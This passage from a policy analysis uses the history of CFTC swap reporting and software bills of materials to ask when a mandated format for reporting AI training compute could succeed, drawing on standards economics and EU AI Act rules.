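The CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020) adopted more than 120 data elements with set definitions. Each swap now has a Unique Transaction Identifier, an international code that lets officials recognise the same deal in different databases. Companies identify themselves and each other with a Legal Entity Identifier, so that "JPMorgan", "JP Morgan Chase" and "JPMC" aren't recorded as three companies. If a trading partner is eligible for this identifier but doesn't have one, a financial company reporting the swap must get one for it, or tell the CFTC if it can't, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC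 Overhauls Swaps Reporting Rules* (2020).

| | Rule of January 2012 | Rules of November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Primary economic terms, with minimum lists for each type of swap | More than 120 data elements with common definitions |
| Code for each swap | The CFTC's own Unique Swap Identifier | The international Unique Transaction Identifier |
| Code for each company | Legal Entity Identifier, with gaps | Wider duties to obtain one, and yearly renewal for dealers and trading venues |
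| Checking | Repositories had to confirm the data with both parties | The company that reports a swap must verify its own data |

The new fields took effect in December 2022, almost eleven years after the original rule. A shared file format has taken even longer. European regulators began requiring ISO 20022, a standard for financial messages, for these reports in April 2024. The CFTC planned to use the same standard but appears to have put off requiring it when the new fields took effect.

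The CFTC's *Certain Swap Data Repository and Data Reporting Requirements* (2020) addressed data accuracy separately. The CFTC does not appear to have published an overall error rate from before or after the changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the data improved.

### Why the first version went wrong

The poor format best explains the problems with the CFTC's data. The agency needed the data for its own work, so lack of demand wasn't the cause. Companies were legally required to report, so they couldn't switch to a better alternative.

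The CFTC enforced that duty. It fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million over faulty swap reports in 2015, and in 2023 it ordered Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America to pay more than $50 million in total, mostly for reporting failures. Fines can push a bank to file on time and correct its mistakes, but they can't make two banks interpret a vague field the same way.

Timing also contributed, because companies started reporting about five years before international regulators agreed on common definitions. Starting early was probably the right decision. Waiting would have avoided an expensive rebuild, but it would have left regulators with almost no data on the swaps market for those five years, soon after a crisis had shown how badly they needed it. Even so, the CFTC could have defined more of the fields itself in 2012 and aligned them with other countries' definitions later.

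The EU's form for AI models has a similar weakness, since no binding rule says how to calculate the compute total. But so few developers are above the EU's threshold that the AI Office could contact each one directly. The CFTC had to combine data from "many hundreds of reporting parties" and several repositories, according to a statement published with its 2020 rule.

### Software bills of materials

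Most software contains components that other people wrote. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that thousands of programs use to record their activity. Many organisations didn't know whether they were affected because they had no list of the components in the software they had bought.

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is such a list. President Biden had promoted SBOMs seven months earlier in Executive Order 14028, which aimed to improve the security of software sold to the government. In July 2021 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published the minimum elements of an SBOM. They included seven data fields. If Fennimore sold a program that contained Log4j, its entry for that component might look like this:

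| Field | Fennimore's entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Apache Software Foundation |
| Component | log4j-core |
| Version | 2.14.1 |
| Other unique identifier | The component's code in a public package registry |
| Dependency | Included in Fennimore Assistant 3.2 |
| Author of the SBOM | Fennimore |
| Date and time | 30 November 2021, 09:00 UTC |

A customer's security software could find Log4j 2.14.1 in the list, match it to the flaw, and warn the customer to update the program. This works only if the list gives the correct component and version and the software can read the file.

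NTIA required SBOMs to be machine-readable but did not choose a single format. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of SBOMs on the code-sharing site GitHub, lists SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags as the three usual formats. Accepting several formats let suppliers keep their existing tools, but a customer with many suppliers needed software that could read all three and recognise the same component in each. Matching components is difficult because there are also competing codes for identifying them.

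### A valid file can still be a bad list

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can follow its format perfectly and still leave out half the components. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* (2024) found 14 tools for judging SBOM quality. Nine checked only whether the file had the right structure. The other five also checked things such as whether the minimum elements were present and whether the identifiers had the correct form. None of these checks would reveal a component that the supplier's software had failed to detect.

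In early 2023 Chainguard, a software security company, reported that only about 1 per cent of the roughly 3,000 software bills of materials (SBOMs) it had tested contained all the minimum elements. Free tools had generated these automatically, so a supplier who prepared one carefully for a customer might well do better.

Suppliers depend on tools to generate SBOMs because a large program can have thousands of components. Yet researchers had done little to test whether the tools follow the standards, according to *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026). Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 55,444 SBOMs that six tools had generated from 3,287 software projects, and repeated the evaluation a year later. In the almost five years between Biden's order and their study, a supplier could not easily tell whether its SBOM was incomplete because of its own mistake or because of the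 tool.

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many federal suppliers provide SBOMs. Suppliers give them to individual customers, so there is no central collection like the SEC's database of company accounts.

### From a standard form to each agency's choice

The government's main compulsory document was a signed statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices. In September 2022 the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies to obtain this statement, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, wrote a common form for it. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM, but they didn't have to.

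The Biden administration gave an instruction to add the form to the government's general purchasing rules. The Trump administration withdrew that instruction, which many in the industry took as a sign that it disliked the form, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

On 23 January 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended the requirement for agencies to collect the common secure software attestation form. Agencies may still use the form and may add a contract term requiring a supplier to provide a current software bill of materials (SBOM) on request. For a cloud service, the SBOM should describe the software actually running. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), OMB's reasons were that the old policy kept agencies from developing requirements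 suited to their own needs and did not account for the dangers of insecure hardware. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a standardised, government-wide approach.

A supplier to several agencies may now face different demands from each, and some will be stricter than before. In July 2025 the Pentagon set out requirements for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system. Suppliers must provide a complete bill of materials for hardware, software, microelectronics, chemicals and raw materials, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025).

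In July 2026, six months after OMB's change, CISA and agencies from several other countries replaced the 2021 version with CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new fields include each component's licence, the name of the tool that generated the SBOM and the context in which it was generated, according to GRC Report's *CISA Updates Software Bill of Materials Guidance to Expand Supply Chain Transparency*. The last two should help customers judge how far to trust an SBOM, because a tool that runs while a developer builds a program can usually detect more of its components than one that examines the finished product. The minimum elements also apply to AI software, though ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian cybersecurity agency, notes that AI systems may need additional ones.

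### Why SBOMs have struggled

Weak requirements are probably the main reason. Under the 2022 policy, a supplier that produced no SBOM lost nothing unless an agency had asked for one. The FDA's rule on trial data is much stronger, because a drug company that ignores it can't get its application reviewed.

The shortage of users may be almost as important, though the evidence for it is indirect. An SBOM is useful to an agency that matches it every day against lists of known flaws. If the agency only stores the file, nobody will notice if it is incomplete, so the supplier has little reason to improve it.

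The format was partly to blame. Three file formats and several kinds of identifier made SBOMs harder to use, and the original seven fields did not show how the supplier had made the list. The 2026 revision could fix most of these problems, but it might not lead any agency to ask for an SBOM.

Some of the early quality problems arose because NTIA set the minimum elements before there were dependable tools to produce them. That doesn't explain OMB's decision in 2026, because the tools had had almost five years to improve by then. OMB let each agency decide what evidence of security it needed, rather than offering a better format. This may suit an agency with unusual systems, but it makes suppliers harder to compare across the government.

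## Under what conditions would a mandated compute format succeed?

If a government made AI developers report training compute in a fixed format, most of them would probably file, because the rule would cover few companies and they already keep the records. It is less certain that the figures would be comparable or that anyone would use them. Both problems have occurred under earlier mandates. The SEC got companies to file tagged accounts long before many investors used the data, and the CFTC received swap reports that its staff could not combine. Of the six historical formats, the FDA's standard for trial data comes closest to succeeding on filing, comparability and use.

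### Why companies rarely settle on a format by themselves

Economists began to model the choice between standards in the 1980s. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) covers products such as the telephone, which is worth more to each owner when more people have one. In its model, a customer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is the product's value on its own and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of y users. If two firms make their products compatible, their networks merge and y rises for the customers of both.

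Firms may still reject compatibility that would benefit society as a whole, because they can't collect all the benefits. Suppose a common compute form would cost developers $5 million in total and save them $3 million in duplicate paperwork, while saving regulators and researchers another $4 million. The savings total $7 million, so the form is worth having, but developers would reject it because they would lose $2 million. In the model, any firm can also veto a joint standard, and a firm that expects to lose from the standard will veto it unless the others can compensate it.

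Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility because it lets smaller rivals share their main advantage. Large AI developers have behaved differently, and several founded the group that wrote the Frontier Model Forum's counting principles. This is not very surprising, because a common form wouldn't give a rival access to anyone's customers. For the same reason, Fennimore gains very little when another company fills in the same form. A compute format therefore can't count on the network effects that helped TCP/IP spread without a general mandate.

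*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses a simple game to explain why even firms that want a common standard may fail to agree on one. Suppose Fennimore estimates compute from chip records and a rival does so from the model's size. Both would save money by using the same method, but whichever company switches has to rebuild some software. The invented numbers below show each company's gain.

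| | Rival counts from the chips | Rival counts from the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fennimore counts from the chips** | Fennimore 8, rival 6 | 3 each |
| **Fennimore counts from the model** | 3 each | Fennimore 6, rival 8 |

Both companies do better with either common method than with none, and once they share one, neither gains by switching alone. But each gets 2 points more if the shared method is its own rather than the other's. If that advantage were close to zero, they might agree on a method in a single meeting. The larger it is, the harder each company will push for its own method.

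Some parts of a compute format would therefore be much easier to impose than others. Developers lose little if a regulator asks for FLOP instead of petaFLOP/s-days, since both units measure the same total (one petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64×10^19 FLOP). But a rule on how to count compute used for synthetic data or distillation can determine whether a model is over a threshold, so developers have good reason to fight over it.

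Timing makes agreement harder still. Farrell and Saloner (1986) argue in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that the first users to switch to a new standard bear a disproportionate share of the burden, since most others still use the old one. Everyone may then wait for someone else to go first, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess inertia". The opposite mistake, "excess momentum", can happen because people who adopt a new standard ignore the harm to those still using the old one.

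A mandate can overcome inertia by making everyone switch together. Farrell and Simcoe consider this fairly uncontroversial when the gains from agreeing are large and nobody has much reason to prefer one option, as with which side of the road to drive on. In highly technical fields, however, officials may lack expertise, companies may capture the process, and everyone may get stuck with a poor choice.

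### Seven conditions and six cases

These arguments and the six historical cases suggest seven conditions for success. A case fits a condition if the format took hold when the condition was present, or struggled when it was absent. The table lists the cases that fit each condition and those that contradict it.

| Condition | Why it might matter | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
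| A stable quantity to measure | The regulator is less likely to fix the wrong rule | Company accounts, trial data, carbon dioxide | Swaps: dealers knew the terms of their contracts, but the first format still failed |
| An existing industry practice | Companies have less to change | Trial data, emissions; GOSIP, where practice favoured a rival | Accounts: few companies used XBRL before they had to |
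| A recipient that uses the data | Someone notices errors and asks for corrections | Trial data, emissions; probably SBOMs, which had few known users | Swaps: the CFTC needed the data from the start |
| A credible penalty | Companies pay for the format while others get most of the benefit | Accounts, trial data, emissions; SBOMs, which most suppliers could skip | Swaps: the CFTC could fine companies, but the fields were too vague |
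| A trial or phase-in | Bad fields come to light before everyone depends on them | Accounts, trial data; swaps, where dealers began within a year of the rule | Emissions: data collection began about three months after the rule. GOSIP: agencies had two years' notice |
| A body that revises the format | Products and methods change | Accounts, with yearly updates; swaps, after the 2020 rebuild | GOSIP: NIST's review ended the requirement instead of repairing it |
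| Protection of secrets | Companies resist less and can report more detail | Emissions, where the EPA's tool checks sensitive inputs without keeping them | None clearly; the other cases barely test it |

Swaps are the most useful case because the first format failed even though so many of the conditions were present. A penalty can therefore get companies to file without making their figures comparable.

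The emissions programme suggests that familiar methods can partly make up for a lack of preparation time. The EPA gave companies very little time to prepare, but many of them already knew the methods it used. A long trial matters more when the method is new, as XBRL was to most companies.

Six cases can't show which conditions are necessary, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways and six cases cover at most six. People can attribute the failure of SBOMs to weak penalties or to a shortage of users, depending on what they already believe, and the cases don't settle which explanation is right. All six cases are American and fairly well known. They exclude formats that failed early and quietly, as well as those that worked so smoothly that nobody wrote about them. It is also easy to decide that a condition was "present" after learning the outcome.

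Farrell and Simcoe say there is little evidence on the costs and benefits of different ways of reaching a common standard, and some economists doubt that markets often settle on inferior standards. The conditions are best used as a checklist for finding weak points in a proposal, and can't be used to estimate the odds that it will work.

### How training compute measures up

A FLOP will be the same amount of arithmetic in ten years, but what belongs in the total is changing quickly. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before companies released models specialised in reasoning. Among the makers of those models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or compute, so the researchers relied partly on informal conversations with employees of AI companies. This shows how hard it would be for a regulator to write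 a good counting rule alone.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines say that a precise and exhaustive list of what to count is "not feasible", so fixing a single total in law would be risky. Separate fields for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data would be safer, because a regulator could change which ones it adds together. Westover and Sheffield propose a sensible test for categories of AI work: experts should mostly agree on where an activity belongs, even if they disagree about how useful it is. Training stages come closer to passing this test than "capabilities research" does, though a regulator would still need to define text generation during reinforcement learning.

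Growth in compute is a smaller problem for the format than for the threshold, because the form could stay the same even if many more companies had to fill it in. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest model was trained with 2.5×10^24 FLOP would reach the European threshold in a year.

**Industry practice** for tracking compute is well developed within companies, but shared methods are not. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that developers will have to track training compute anyway, for example to work out energy use. Anthropic can already divide its research compute by purpose. Similarly, some power plants had monitors in their chimneys before the EPA asked for their emissions. But those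 monitors produced comparable readings, while companies' compute totals still depend on what each company counts.

A mandated compute format may be most likely to fail because its **recipient** has little use for the figures. In Europe, the AI Office needs a compute figure to decide whether a model is over 10^25 FLOP. After that, it has no obvious daily use for the number, and a report of 3×10^25 instead of 4×10^25 might go unnoticed. The FDA's reviewers, by contrast, can't assess a drug without the trial data. The AI Office's staff time is also scarce. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

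If a government limited how much compute companies could use, demand for a reporting format would rise, but so would companies' incentive to cheat. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method for tracking a company's compute would not be reliable under those conditions. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, though nobody has tested this on a real company. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, whose job would include monitoring its compute figures, and this might provide some early evidence.

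Compute reports would also go to several governments, which face a version of Fennimore's game. The EU and the American states would all gain from sharing a format, but each would prefer the one that fits its existing law. They can share a form even if their thresholds differ. If a filing lists each training stage separately, the EU can include synthetic data and compare the sum with its threshold of 10^25, while California can leave it out and compare the sum with 10^26.

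The EU has a **penalty** large enough to matter. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. However, these penalties apply to breaches of the Act. Because the Act doesn't prescribe a format, a company that sends a vague but truthful letter may not have breached it. The FDA's approach would be more precise, since a regulator could treat a notification as incomplete until every required field had a valid entry. The EU would probably need to change the law to adopt this approach.

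A trial of the draft form would be unusually easy because so few companies are involved. A regulator could send all of them the records of one invented training run and ask each to fill in the form. If half reported 8.4×10^25 FLOP and the rest 1.12×10^26, the rule on recomputation would need rewriting. Because the run is invented, the trial would reveal no company's secrets, and differences between real models could not be mistaken for disagreements about the rule. The CFTC might have found many of its problems this way before millions of swap reports arrived.

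Waiting for a perfect format also has a drawback. The announcement of the DIVX video disc temporarily slowed DVD sales, according to research that Farrell and Simcoe cite, presumably because buyers waited to see which format would win. AI companies may similarly put off improving their records if they expect a European standard that takes years to arrive.

No body exists yet to revise the format. The Commission promises to review its guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary, but sets no schedule. The Frontier Model Forum could update its own principles faster, though its members have an obvious interest in the result. The UK's AI Security Institute is working on best practice with developers, but it does not appear to have proposed a rule for counting compute.

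A standards committee would bring in more expertise but could be slow. Farrell and Simcoe point out that the internet's standards body took longer to agree as the internet became commercially important, which is a reason to begin before companies have invested heavily in different reporting systems. They also describe a combined approach that often works better in theory, in which a committee gathers information and a powerful outsider decides if the committee can't agree. The AI Act already allows something like this, because the Commission can write common specifications if the European standards organisations fail to deliver standards.

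Regulators should be able to protect developers' trade secrets. EU law requires the Commission to protect the business information it collects. A regulator could also leave the most sensitive fields, such as parameter and token counts, out of the routine filing and have an auditor inspect them, or it could use a tool like the EPA's.

### Four ways to design the rule

A government could get comparable compute figures without prescribing a file format. It could require the same fields in any format, set only the counting rule, or offer a voluntary form that makes compliance easier to prove.

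| Design | What the government fixes | Would the figures be comparable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compulsory file format | Fields, units, counting rule and file structure | Yes, if the counting rule is clear | Takes longest to agree and is awkward to revise |
| Common fields in any format | Fields and units | Partly, because companies may count differently within a field | Officials have to copy the figures into one place |
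| A shared counting rule only | What belongs in the total and how to estimate it | The totals would be, but not the stages behind them | Hard to check, or to recalculate if the rule changes |
| A voluntary form that eases proof of compliance | A form with legal advantages for companies that use it | Only among its users, and only with a common counting rule | The companies of most interest may decline |

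Regulators mostly don't need the **compulsory file** yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. With three filings for each model and ten numbers in each filing, officials would receive at most 600 numbers, which one person could type into a spreadsheet in a day or two. The SEC couldn't enter its data by hand because it had thousands of companies and far more figures in each report.

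A single file format would become more valuable if more companies filed reports or several governments wanted to exchange them. Until then, software can translate between formats as long as the contents match. Economists call such software a converter, and it means companies don't have to agree on one format. A converter can easily turn petaFLOP/s-days into FLOP, but the list of fields matters more than the file format because no converter can divide a total into training stages that the company never reported.

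**Common fields** would give officials those stages, but developers could still count different things in each field. Under "reinforcement learning", one developer might count only the compute used for updates, while another also includes the compute used to generate text and run the reference model. The CFTC's first swap rule had much the same defect, because it listed fields that companies could interpret for themselves.

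With a **counting rule** alone, both developers would arrive at the same number, which is the most useful single step towards fair thresholds. The Commission could adopt this rule through a delegated act without creating a new form. But if it later changed the rule to exclude private synthetic data, an official who had only Fennimore's total could not tell whether the company was still over the threshold. Every company would have to recalculate, and comparisons with earlier years would depend on whether it had kept its old records.

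The EU now has the **voluntary form**. The prospect of less scrutiny and smaller fines has persuaded a much larger share of leading developers to sign up than the share of listed companies that joined the SEC's voluntary trial. Meta did not sign, xAI did not sign the transparency part, and signatories can still choose how to count compute.

Pairing each field with a counting rule would fix most of these problems at modest cost. A regulator would require perhaps ten numbers, define exactly what goes into each, and accept them in a spreadsheet or another machine-readable file. It could also offer an optional template. This would be less elegant than a full technical standard, but a bad choice would be easier to undo.

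The EU could introduce a mandated format gradually. Signatories already record most of the basic figures, so the AI Office could ask a few volunteers for a breakdown by training stage and compare how they filled it in. The fields that produced consistent answers could go into a standard or a binding rule first. Distillation would probably have to wait, because researchers and companies still disagree about how much of a parent model's compute to count.
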